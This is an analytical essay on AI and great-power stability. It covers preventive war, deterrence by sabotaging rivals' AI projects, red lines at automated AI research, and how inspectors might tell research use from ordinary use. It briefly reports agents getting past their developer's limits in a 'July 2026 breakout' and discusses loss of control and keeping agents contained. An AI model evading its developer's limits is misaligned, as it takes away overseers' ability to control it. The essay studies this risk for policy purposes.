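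Patell and Guest identify two further obstacles to a credible promise about AI. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a state that has become far richer and stronger. For example, trading partners could threaten to punish a broken promise, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need them. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people in charge may change, or may change their minds once domination is within reach. Even if a president's assurance is sincere, a rival can infer little from it about what the next president will do.

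The task may be easier than the pure model suggests, because a real rival would be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. Measures that lowered the rival's estimate of the danger might then be enough to prevent an attack. If the rival expected to catch up eventually, the assurance would only have to last until then. In Fearon's model, the rising state can also avoid war by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when a state that gained territory let its neighbours make compensating gains.

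### What if nobody controls the result?

The danger of losing control does not depend on anyone's intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues say that if people began a full-speed intelligence recursion with today's safeguards, loss of control would be "highly likely and the default". Their reasons are that current safeguards are unreliable and that developers cannot rehearse the later stages of a recursion without running the risk they want to avoid.

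These are reasons for concern, but they do not show how likely the feared outcome is. The OpenAI breakout of July 2026 showed that agents can get past the limits their developer sets. OpenAI still regained control, and METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of the same month to be low. Neither case involved a recursion, so neither is much evidence of how one would end.

Competition could make states accept a higher risk of losing control of an AI system. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials who thought they were about to lose a race might accept a chance of losing control above one in ten. A rival would then need to be convinced that the leading state was competent as well as peaceful. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even allies would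 be alarmed, because an uncontrolled system would threaten them too.

### Is it really the most destabilising use?

Governments could use AI for many alarming purposes other than building better AI. The table compares four of them with automated AI research. The entries are rough judgements because most of these uses do not yet exist in their advanced forms.

| Use | How fast it could shift power | Whether a rival could recover | Likely warning |
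|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Months to years | Perhaps, by copying or stealing models before the leader exploits its lead | Little, if the work looks like ordinary software development |
| Cyber-attack | Hours or days after preparation | Usually, though power transformers can take years to replace | Almost none |
| Missile defence | Years | Probably, by adding warheads and decoys | Long, because tests and interceptor sites are visible |
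| Military planning | Gradually, then suddenly in a war | Yes, by adopting similar tools, unless it has already lost | Little before the fighting starts |
| Mass surveillance | Years | A foreign state loses little directly, but citizens may never escape it | Long, because it needs equipment across a whole country |

Cyber-attack is faster than automated AI research and gives less warning. It could also do enormous damage before the victim had time to respond, whereas automated research harms nobody until someone uses the results or loses control of them. Missile defence is slower but directly threatens nuclear deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union took that danger seriously enough to limit missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, even though these were purely defensive.

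A rival state might fear automated AI research most because it could produce advantages in many areas. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the ability to develop and field breakthroughs faster than everyone else matters more than any single weapon. A state that found a way to track submarines would gain one advantage, and its rivals would know roughly what they had to counter. A state with much better AI researchers might gain several advantages at once, including some that nobody had foreseen.

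That makes it potentially the most destabilising use, if the speed-up is large and better AI turns into power over other states fairly quickly. If AI research only became about twice as fast, a rival would have more reason to fear cyber-attacks on its power grid. How much warning rivals would get is also disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, while their critic David Abecassis has suggested that it could take days to weeks. Rivals could respond to the slower version as it happened, but the faster one would leave them little choice but to guess that it was coming and act beforehand.

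Experts also disagree about whether speed is the problem. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) is the most dangerous, because states cannot tell what their rivals have. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that the speed of the race already leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Automated research could combine both dangers, because it could bring rapid progress that takes place mostly in secret.

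A lagging state might worry less about the leader's future weapons than about an attack on its own laboratories while it tries to catch up. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of preventive war to be low, but they think a state that already had a monopoly on advanced AI would be relatively more likely to start one to protect that monopoly.

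### Do officials in Washington and Beijing hold this fear?

A government can act on mistaken fears about AI. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that a state might attack because it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, even if that belief was a fantasy. Officials' beliefs therefore matter as much as whether Fearon is right, but there is little public evidence of them.

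There is better evidence of American ambition than of American fear. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and proposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The proposal isn't government policy, but Chinese analysts could easily read it as a statement of American aims. Patell and Guest point to contracts worth up to $200 million that the Pentagon awarded to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts show that the military wants AI from these companies, but not that anyone in the Pentagon expects a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja say that many American security analysts know the argument about automated research, but they don't name any of these analysts.

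They write that "We should assume that Chinese analysts are just as alert", but cite no Chinese official or document. Delaney writes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, though he too gives no names. He still thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will come to expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, partly because he expects China's awareness of AI to grow.

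The most concrete evidence from Chinese writing concerns an older system, AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If their successors see OpenAI or Anthropic the same way, Washington's assurance that private companies are acting on their own would do little to reassure Beijing. But a Chinese strategist could see the companies this way and still regard automated research as ordinary engineering.

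A state that tries to reassure its rivals may frighten them instead. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, describes the dilemma in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2025), while commenting on RAND's research into preventive attack. He writes that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, so telling officials how powerful it may become could raise the danger, while keeping them ignorant would leave them unprepared. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* concludes that more shared knowledge between states probably lowers the risk of war overall, but that a government might become more frightened if it learned how far its rival had got.

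## Would the threat of sabotage deter automated AI research or make matters worse?

A state that fears a rival's AI project could sabotage it instead of going to war or waiting. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because a government that expects its project to be sabotaged has less reason to start it. Their critics worry that the threat would deter nobody, or would lead to an attack on a laboratory doing ordinary work.

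### How the threat would keep the peace

Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence by sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They say it already describes the position of the AI powers, because frontier projects are fairly easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. They therefore want states to keep their projects open to disruption, so that the threat stays credible.

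There is little evidence that MAIM is already in force. David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned against building superintelligence. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Secret sabotage may have gone unnoticed, but a threat can't deter a government that doesn't know about it.

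The threat comes in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. A state might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyber-attacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting at the lowest step gives the other government a chance to back down.

Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, since a state that launches its missiles knows the victim will fire back. MAIM relies on pre-emption, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists would class MAIM as deterrence by denial, which discourages an action by making it likely to fail, rather than deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in return even if the action succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect less of MAIM than nuclear deterrence has delivered. They hope it will hold for some years, until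 states can build something they can verify.

The activity they most want to deter is intelligence recursion. Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects a recursion to take months, and thinks rivals could notice and stop it in that time. This narrow target would let a government keep its chatbots, coding agents and AI-assisted laboratories and give up only the recursion.

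Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how they might respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. These would help them distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable use and avoid attacking data centres that only serve customers.

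Keeping projects open to disruption conflicts with ordinary security. Delaney argues that anyone who wants MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for laboratories, since weaker defences let rivals see what the laboratories are doing and make it more likely that a cyber-attack would succeed without the need for missiles. Anthropic's planned protections against theft would therefore weaken MAIM.

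### Why stop, if stopping costs as much as sabotage?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. They point out that a government loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it, but if it carries on, it at least has a chance of keeping the programme.

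Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a state that keeps racing. If rivals tie their threats to recursion, the state may choose a slower and less frightening method. It would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. And if it hardened its project and refused to talk, it would reveal its intentions and give its rivals grounds for stronger action.

The point about slower methods is the strongest, but it works only if restraint protects a state from sabotage. If Washington expected China to sabotage American data centres whatever happened inside them, it would gain nothing by giving up recursion. The threatening state must therefore also promise to leave alone projects that stay on the right side of the line, and it must be able to tell which ones do. The point about hardening is the weakest, because a laboratory may strengthen its defences to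 keep criminals out or to keep its own agents in.

Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that stopping it is self-defence. Sabotaging a project where AI really was recursively improving itself might count as self-defence, but sabotaging a company that had merely sped up its engineering would be aggression. The attacker would have to judge from outside which kind of project it was attacking.

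That is why the RAND paper warns of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but think the race to superintelligence would create it with or without MAIM. They suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They are right that the fear does not come from their theory. But they also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, which would make a mistaken attack easier to order.

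### Can intelligence recursion serve as a red line?

Abecassis sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. A state must be unable to get the forbidden result without crossing the line, its rivals must be able to see it cross, and everyone must know where the line is. He thinks a red line at recursion meets none of these three conditions.

His first worry is that fully automated research comes so late on the road to superintelligence that a rival would have little time between noticing it and facing a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a slower recursion. They add that if the line did prove too late, states could use the inspections set up to monitor it to enforce an earlier one. The evidence from 2026 so far fits their slower picture, since Anthropic's pace roughly doubled over about a year, but it is little guide to how fast a recursion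 would go once it had begun.

Gradual progress causes a different problem, because a state can advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify a response, a tactic known as "salami slicing". Wildeford and Delaney ask what level of AI development would be too much for China. Anthropic's index rose steeply between February and August 2026, but no single day in that period would have made an obvious trigger. Under Hendrycks and Khoja's strict definition, Anthropic had not crossed the line, because Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area. That definition has the advantage of permitting all the publicly known work. But research may speed up a great deal before it is fully automatic, so a state could gain much of the feared lead without crossing the line.

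Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyber-attack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts enforce laws that use vague words like "reasonable". States could clarify their lines in talks, and mild sabotage could serve as a warning.

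The power grid is an easier case, though, because everyone can see when a cyber-attack cuts off a city's electricity, even if they argue about who did it. The start of a recursion is not as visible, which is Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

States could draw the line earlier, at models capable of automating research, but Abecassis expects this to cover too many models. A model that is unusually good at programming will probably be good at AI research too, whatever its developer built it for. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know less than they do. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training and better tools.

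Abecassis also finds the plan for inspections circular. States would need the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they would not know when to carry out the threat. They could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which he considers unprecedented and likely to meet resistance. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start from each side's own spying and sabotage and to grow into shared verification. That would solve the problem only if the early spying were good enough to show states when to carry out the threat.

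Abecassis would rather draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which rivals could monitor far more easily. A serious drawback is that the same chips serve customers, so limiting them would delay the benefits of AI along with the dangers. In September 2026, *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, still favoured restricting self-improvement, but asked Presidents Xi and Trump to do so by agreement.

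### Would sabotage work, and would anyone risk it?

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and check MAIM for each. They judge that four are missing: a clear red line, visible attacks, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful: the victim's ability to strike back, the success of its strike, and a low risk of losing control of the weapons.

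Hendrycks and Khoja think this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. They argue that a state that attacks first has no need to survive an attack and strike back. They also argue that it doesn't matter whether anyone can attribute the sabotage, because the risk of losing a project is a deterrent whoever is responsible. MAIM therefore doesn't need two of the seven features. But attribution still matters for another part of the plan, which uses mild sabotage to warn a rival that it is nearing the line. A government that cannot tell who damaged its project, or that mistakes the damage for a software fault, receives no warning.

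Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. A developer can restore a copy of its model saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued, but more slowly.

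If the prize is world dominance, the threat of delay may not deter a government. The threatening state would then have to add punishment, such as attacks on other targets, which carries a greater risk of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors deterrence over racing, but it also warns that if projects became very resistant to cyber-attack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

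A would-be saboteur also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber-attack. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American position to show that vague threats work. But a threat that protects the American power grid may also protect American data centres. Delaney adds that China seems to have no way of showing the United States that a strike with its long-range missiles is not nuclear.

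Current norms are another obstacle, because governments treat training an AI model as legitimate business and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Delaney quantifies these doubts in a December 2025 review of the debate. He multiplies his 70% estimate that China will come to fear American superintelligence by a 60% chance that China would then sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and by a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The result is about 25%.

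Some readers thought these figures were too high, and others thought they were too low. One thought that ageing party leaders would find the danger too far-fetched to risk a war over. Another put the chance of low-level sabotage succeeding at about 60%, but thought direct strikes unlikely. This reader expected steady cyber-attacks for a few years, until defences became too strong or training became cheap enough to hide. If the cost of training a given model fell threefold each year, a billion-dollar run would cost about $4 million after five years.

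### When is a strike worth the risk?

An example with invented numbers shows how a state might decide whether to strike a rival. Suppose a strike would do the attacker 20 units of harm, counting retaliation and damage to its reputation, while living under a dominant rival would do it 100. Suppose also that a strike works half the time, and that the attacker puts the chance that its rival is on course for dominance at *p*.

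If the attacker waits, its expected loss is 100*p*. If it strikes, it loses 20 from the strike itself, and the strike fails to prevent dominance half the time. Its expected loss is then 20 + 50*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.4, and above that striking has the lower expected loss. In general, the threshold is the loss from the strike itself divided by the product of the strike's chance of working and the loss from dominance, which here is 20 / (0.5 × 100).

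The rule explains why low-level sabotage is the most likely kind. If a covert cyber-attack cost only 5 and worked as often, the threshold would fall to 0.1, so a mildly worried state might try one. The rule also shows how the danger differs from that of a nuclear standoff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike as (I + (1 − π)D) / π, where I is the cost of launching, D is the damage if the strike fails, and π is the chance that it disarms the enemy.

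With I at 20 and D at 1,000, an even chance of success requires a prize of 1,040, and a one-in-ten chance requires 9,200. A victim with well-protected missiles can keep π, the chance of success, close to zero, so both sides can safely wait. The paper argues that a state falling behind in AI has no such protection, since it suffers whether the leader succeeds or loses control. This assumes that the leader would gain complete dominance, which Fearon's objection about hidden and mobile warheads makes doubtful against a nuclear power.

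Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making America's AI industry more resilient, drawing on the steps that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If resilience cut the chance of a successful strike from a half to a quarter, the threshold would double to 0.8. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against hardening because a rival that sees its chance of sabotage disappearing may use it while it still can. The calculation leaves out this risk.

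Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Assurance can reduce the harm that a rival expects from losing the race. If that harm fell from 100 to 50, the threshold would again be 0.8, even if strikes were as effective as before. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes that states publicly agree to punish any cheater by more than it gained. His plan faces the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe, because a state that had won a decisive advantage might be able to withstand the penalty.

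How much assurance can achieve depends on what each side wants. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the AI race to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Threats are dangerous in Chicken because a misjudgement destroys both sides. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, so information helps only if cheating is penalised.

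*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes earlier work that treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If they are right, convincing a rival of one's restraint would prevent most of the racing that MAIM relies on sabotage to prevent. That seems plausible if both governments fear losing control of AI, but less plausible if either thinks it can win safely.

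### Why a poor signal is dangerous

Suppose the rival initially estimates a 0.2 probability that the other state is bidding for dominance. This is well below the threshold of 0.4, so it leaves the project alone. It then receives a signal, perhaps a change in a data centre's activity, that occurs in 80% of cases where the other state is bidding for dominance and in 20% of harmless ones.

Out of 100 such situations, 20 are real bids and 80 are harmless. The alarm sounds in 16 of each, so an alarm raises the rival's estimate of the probability of a real bid to 0.5, and the rival strikes. No alarm sounds in the other 68, of which only 4 are real bids, so silence lowers the estimate to about 0.06. The table compares this signal with a worse one and a better one.

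| Real bids that trigger an alarm | Harmless projects that trigger an alarm | Estimate after an alarm | Estimate after silence | Harmless projects struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.27 | 0.14 | None |
| 80% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 20% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.83 | 0.01 | 5% |

The rival is right to ignore the least accurate signal, which never raises its estimate above the threshold for attacking. The moderately accurate signal is more dangerous because it is good enough to act on but still often wrong. It reduces the rival's expected loss only from 20 to 18.4, while raising a harmless laboratory's chance of being attacked from zero to one in five. A government that opened its laboratories to this sort of observation to reassure an already fairly calm rival would make its own position worse.

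Suppose instead that the rival is frightened and starts with an estimate of 0.5. News coverage could raise its estimate that far. For example, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of the American defence press that experts thought superintelligence might arrive within a year. Without access to any signal, this rival strikes. With the 80% signal, silence lowers its estimate to 0.2 and it waits, so a harmless laboratory escapes attack four times out of five. Imperfect information therefore protects the laboratory when its rival is about to strike, even though it endangers the laboratory when its rival is calm.

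The absence of an alarm reassures a rival only if a real bid for dominance would probably have set one off, and a state making such a bid will try to hide it. If hiding cut the chance of detection from 80% to 40%, a frightened rival that saw no alarm would still put the probability of a bid at about 0.43, and it would strike anyway. The more harmful error is a false alarm while the rival is calm and a missed bid once it is afraid.

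Reassurance is more useful if it starts early. In the example, a rival that starts with an estimate of 0.2 lowers it to 0.06 after one quiet period. If a false alarm follows, the estimate rises only to 0.2, and the rival does not strike. Without the quiet period, the same alarm would have raised the estimate to 0.5. This assumes that the signal's errors are independent and that the laboratory has not changed what it does between the quiet period and the alarm. That is a lot to assume when developers can switch their chips to research so quickly.

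## Can research use be told apart from ordinary use?

A rival can only raise accurate alarms if it can observe some difference between the activity it fears and harmless work. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only serve customers, which assumes that inspectors could find such a difference. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, doubts that Washington or Beijing would draw the distinction accurately and in time. In his example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service.

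### Why a visible difference eases a security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that a security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and almost disappears when the weapons that protect a state differ from those that threaten its neighbours. A state that builds a line of forts, for example, becomes safer without endangering anyone, because forts cannot be moved across a border. When defensive and offensive weapons differ in this way, peaceful states can recognise each other, an aggressor reveals itself when it starts buying offensive weapons, and governments can identify which weapons to ban.

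Few weapons are as easy to classify as offensive or defensive as forts are. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, to cover its attack on Israel in 1973. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it one faced. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, answered such doubts by saying that practical people could still recognise clear cases of each kind, even if the line between them was blurred.

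AI also has clear cases. A chatbot that answers a bank's customers is ordinary use, while thousands of agents designing their successor without human help are the research use that rivals fear. Most of developers' internal use of AI now falls between the two.

### Where automated AI research falls

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe adapted Jervis's idea to technologies with both military and civilian uses, describing each technology by two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would see. Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies, and the table gives one example of each combination of the two variables.

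| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | High | Low | The superpowers agreed limits and could check them from outside |
| Warships | High | High | Naval powers agreed limits in 1922 and 1930 and relied on their own intelligence to check them |
| Nuclear technology | Low | Low | States accepted intrusive inspections |
| Space technology since 1970 | Low | High | Repeated talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |

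Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". Inspectors need to look closely, but close inspection is too risky for states to allow. In the 1980s, for instance, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. American officials thought that inspections thorough enough to tell a repair craft from a weapon would reveal too much about their other military and commercial systems.

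Applying this theory to automated AI research extends it beyond its original scope in two ways. Vaynman and Volpe left out means of production, and an AI that builds AI is effectively one. They also distinguish military from civilian uses, whereas a rival worried about intelligence recursion wants to distinguish two activities that both look commercial. The theory's two variables still help, because the rival faces the same trade-off between seeing enough and seeing too much.

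Vaynman and Volpe use four features to judge how easily two uses of a technology can be told apart, and automated AI research is hard to distinguish from ordinary use on all four. Agents doing research run on the same chips as agents serving customers. The development path is also the same, because the training that teaches a model to repair a customer's software also teaches it to repair training code. Deployment is similar, since in both cases a finished model issues commands and acts on the results. Switching a model to research takes only as long as typing a new instruction, whereas a country with a civilian nuclear programme would still have to produce bomb material and build a weapon.

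Research use is also closely integrated with other uses. An inspector who read agents' work records to find the research would also see customers' code and the developer's unpublished methods. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking a single training run there could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips and which sites support national security work.

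Automated AI research therefore belongs in the dead zone, though probably near its edge. The version rivals fear needs a frontier model and a very large number of chips, which only a few companies have. Daley places frontier computing somewhere between missile silos, which anyone can see and recognise, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A rival can find the buildings that matter but cannot easily tell what happens inside them. American officials had the same problem with nuclear plants in the 1960s, but those plants did little besides nuclear work, so inspections revealed little about other activities.

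NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors could count and cap. This objection is fair for coding agents but less convincing for large training runs, which need chips, power and coordination on a scale that Daley considers reasonably visible. Many of the improvements that agents find produce a stronger model only after such a run, so a rival watching training runs would detect some of what it feared, but late. It would also miss gains that need no new run, such as the new abilities that reasoning models can acquire when their developer gives them more computing power per answer.

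### One agent, five employers

The agent in the earlier invented example, which speeds up training code by loading data sooner, could make nearly the same change for five different people.

| Who uses the agent | What the faster code trains | Does it help build a stronger general model? |
|---|---|---|
| A bank | A fraud detector | No |
| An AI start-up that buys access to the agent | The start-up's own general-purpose model | Yes, but for another company |
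| An employee improving the developer's training code | The developer's next frontier model | Yes |
| A safety researcher at the developer | Small models for testing ways to supervise larger ones | Only if the code spreads to other teams |
| A government laboratory | A model that reads satellite images, according to the laboratory | Probably not, but outsiders cannot check |

In every row, the agent reads the code, measures its speed, tries some variants and writes a report. Someone who saw only the agent's commands could not reliably sort the five jobs into research and ordinary use. The bank's engineers might even use the same open-source training software as the developer.

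The term "internal use" does not cover everything rivals fear. If a start-up used a developer's agent to do AI research, the developer's accounts would record the work as ordinary sales. A government could therefore hide a research programme by having a friendly company buy the computing power as a customer.

The employee's case is the one rivals worry about, but the next morning the same employee may ask the same agent to speed up a small model that sorts customer complaints. The safety researcher's case can change after her work is done, because if she adds the faster code to a company-wide library, the next frontier training run will use it, whatever her purpose was.

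The government laboratory would probably alarm a rival most, because the work is secret and the customer is a state. But its satellite-image model may contribute less to intelligence recursion than a routine change to a company's training code, so a rival that ranked the five jobs by who was paying for them would get the order wrong.

The useful difference between research use and ordinary use is where the resulting code ends up. Work could count as research use if its result helps to build a model more capable than the one that did the work, because this feedback makes recursive improvement possible. This definition is clear in principle, but an inspector applying it would need the history of the developer's code and might have to wait weeks to see whether a change reached a large training run.

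### Where could a line go?

Nobody can reliably classify single tasks, so it makes more sense to measure a developer as a whole. IFP asks companies to publish figures for four possible thresholds: how much people direct the work, how many chips run AI-designed research, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and how fast models improve. It also proposes that companies move resources away from the most dangerous research after crossing a risk threshold, but leaves the threshold values to later analysis.

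A line based on whether people direct the research comes closest to the definition of intelligence recursion. As long as people choose the problems and approve the results, research cannot go much faster than they can decide, and they can stop it. IFP suggests reporting how often people review or intervene in each type of task.

But supervision can become a formality even if the written procedure stays the same. An engineer who approves 200 changes in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. The line also misses acceleration under human direction, which is how Anthropic achieved most of its speed-up. A university group, however, could cross it by leaving a program to try thousands of settings for a small speech recogniser over a weekend, as researchers did long before agents existed.

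**Share of chips.** A developer that wanted its agents to speed up research dramatically would probably have to give them a lot of hardware. It would do so before the results appeared, which makes the allocation of hardware a better early warning than the quality of the finished models. IFP proposes comparing the computing power used for AI-designed experiments with that used for human-designed ones.

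It is often unclear who designed an experiment. In the earlier example, the engineer set the goal and asked for a final run, but the agent chose the variants. A percentage also doesn't show the total amount of research. A company that gives agents 5% of a million chips is running five times as much AI-led research as one that gives them 50% of 20,000.

A harmless developer could cross a threshold based on the share of its chips used for AI-run research just by losing business. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, of which 60,000 serve customers and 10,000 run experiments that AI agents designed. If a large customer leaves and the developer gives up 40,000 rented chips, the share used for AI-run research rises from 10% to about 17%, although the agents are doing nothing new. A threshold based on the absolute number of chips would avoid this false alarm, but it would flag a large, cautious company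 before a small, reckless one.

A large gap between a developer's internal and released models means that the developer has abilities nobody else can test or prepare for. IFP worries that a growing gap could concentrate power in one company, for example by giving it an advantage in cyber operations. A rival government has a similar reason to care, since a model it has never seen might be used against it.

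The line does not measure how much research a developer automates, however. A developer could automate most of its research with a model it had already released and show no gap between its internal and released models. It could also narrow the gap by releasing a model before it was ready. Careful developers are the most likely to cross the line harmlessly. OpenAI's six months of internal use before releasing GPT-4 would count against it, even if it had spent the whole time on safety tests. A government that required longer testing would therefore make its own companies look more threatening. Faster progress would also widen the gap, even if testing took no longer.

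**The pace of improvement** in a developer's models captures what a rival ultimately cares about, however the developer achieved it. It would reflect research that a friendly customer did for the developer, as long as the results went into the developer's own models. Outsiders can also estimate it for released models without anyone's permission.

Faster progress shows up only after the research has worked, and even then it is hard to measure, as METR's widely varying estimates for Anthropic show. If full automation only maintained the earlier pace, a developer could reach the level of automation that rivals fear without any visible acceleration.

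A harmless developer could cross a threshold for the pace of progress by getting more chips, copying methods or having a good human idea. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost far less to develop than its American competitors. Arnold notes that DeepSeek credited advances in algorithm design, among other things. An alarm based on pace alone might have gone off in Washington over efficient but ordinary engineering. IFP proposes that companies break down their progress into causes such as chips, data and better algorithms. This would help, but a rival would have to trust the breakdown.

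Of the four, the absolute number of chips running agent-designed experiments is probably the most useful single figure, because it limits how fast research can go and changes early. How much humans direct the research matters more but is much harder to measure from outside.

Combining signals would reduce false alarms. Suppose a rival has two signals like the moderately accurate one described earlier, each of which catches 80% of real bids for dominance and wrongly flags 20% of harmless projects. If their errors are independent and the rival acts only when both go off, together they catch 64% of real bids and flag only 4% of harmless projects. If the rival initially put the probability of a real bid at 0.2, it would raise that to 0.8 after a double alarm and lower it to about 0.09 otherwise.

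The errors would not really be independent, though. A company might give its agents more chips and less supervision at the same time just to beat a competitor. A state that wanted to hide a recursion would falsify all its figures together.

### Is "safety research only" a meaningful exemption?

Any limit on automated AI research invites an exemption for work that makes AI safer. IFP suggests moving chips and staff from the riskiest research towards safety, among other things. That requires someone to decide which projects count as safety work.

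Safety methods often improve models in general. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's preferences between answers, partly to make AI pursue what people want. It then became a standard way to turn raw models into commercial chatbots. An April 2026 Anthropic project studied how to supervise stronger models with weaker ones. If the method worked at full scale, developers could train models on hard tasks where no person can reliably check the answers, which would also be useful both for safety and for building stronger models.

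Defensive work can also have offensive uses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tools that find software vulnerabilities may help attackers exploit them, and research on resilience may increase the risks it is meant to reduce. A rival might therefore see an American cyber-defence project as a threat even if it believed the project was meant for defence.

An exemption for automated safety research could become the largest loophole in any agreement. In the April project, people supplied only the problem and the scoring rules. A laboratory that ran ten thousand agents this way would be building and testing a system for recursive self-improvement, which it could turn to capability research by changing the problem and the scoring rules.

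A narrower exemption could still work if it depended on what people do rather than why they do it. Biologists already assign laboratory precautions largely by organism and procedure, since a dangerous virus is no safer when the goal is a vaccine. Similarly, an agreement could exempt work that tests or monitors finished models without training new ones, and work that is published in full and so creates no secret lead. Publication would be a poor condition for research on cyber-attacks or biological weapons, but most work on how models reach their answers, for example, could qualify. The April project would qualify only if Anthropic published the results, and even then only the company would have the experience of running the agents.

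### Does a declared purpose add anything?

A developer could state what each group of chips is for, but the statement is weak evidence if the model, chips and staff would be the same for research as for ordinary use. Suppose every harmless developer declared that it used a cluster only to serve customers, and nine out of ten dangerous developers falsely declared the same. A rival that initially saw a 0.2 probability that the developer was dangerous would lower it only to about 0.18 after the declaration.

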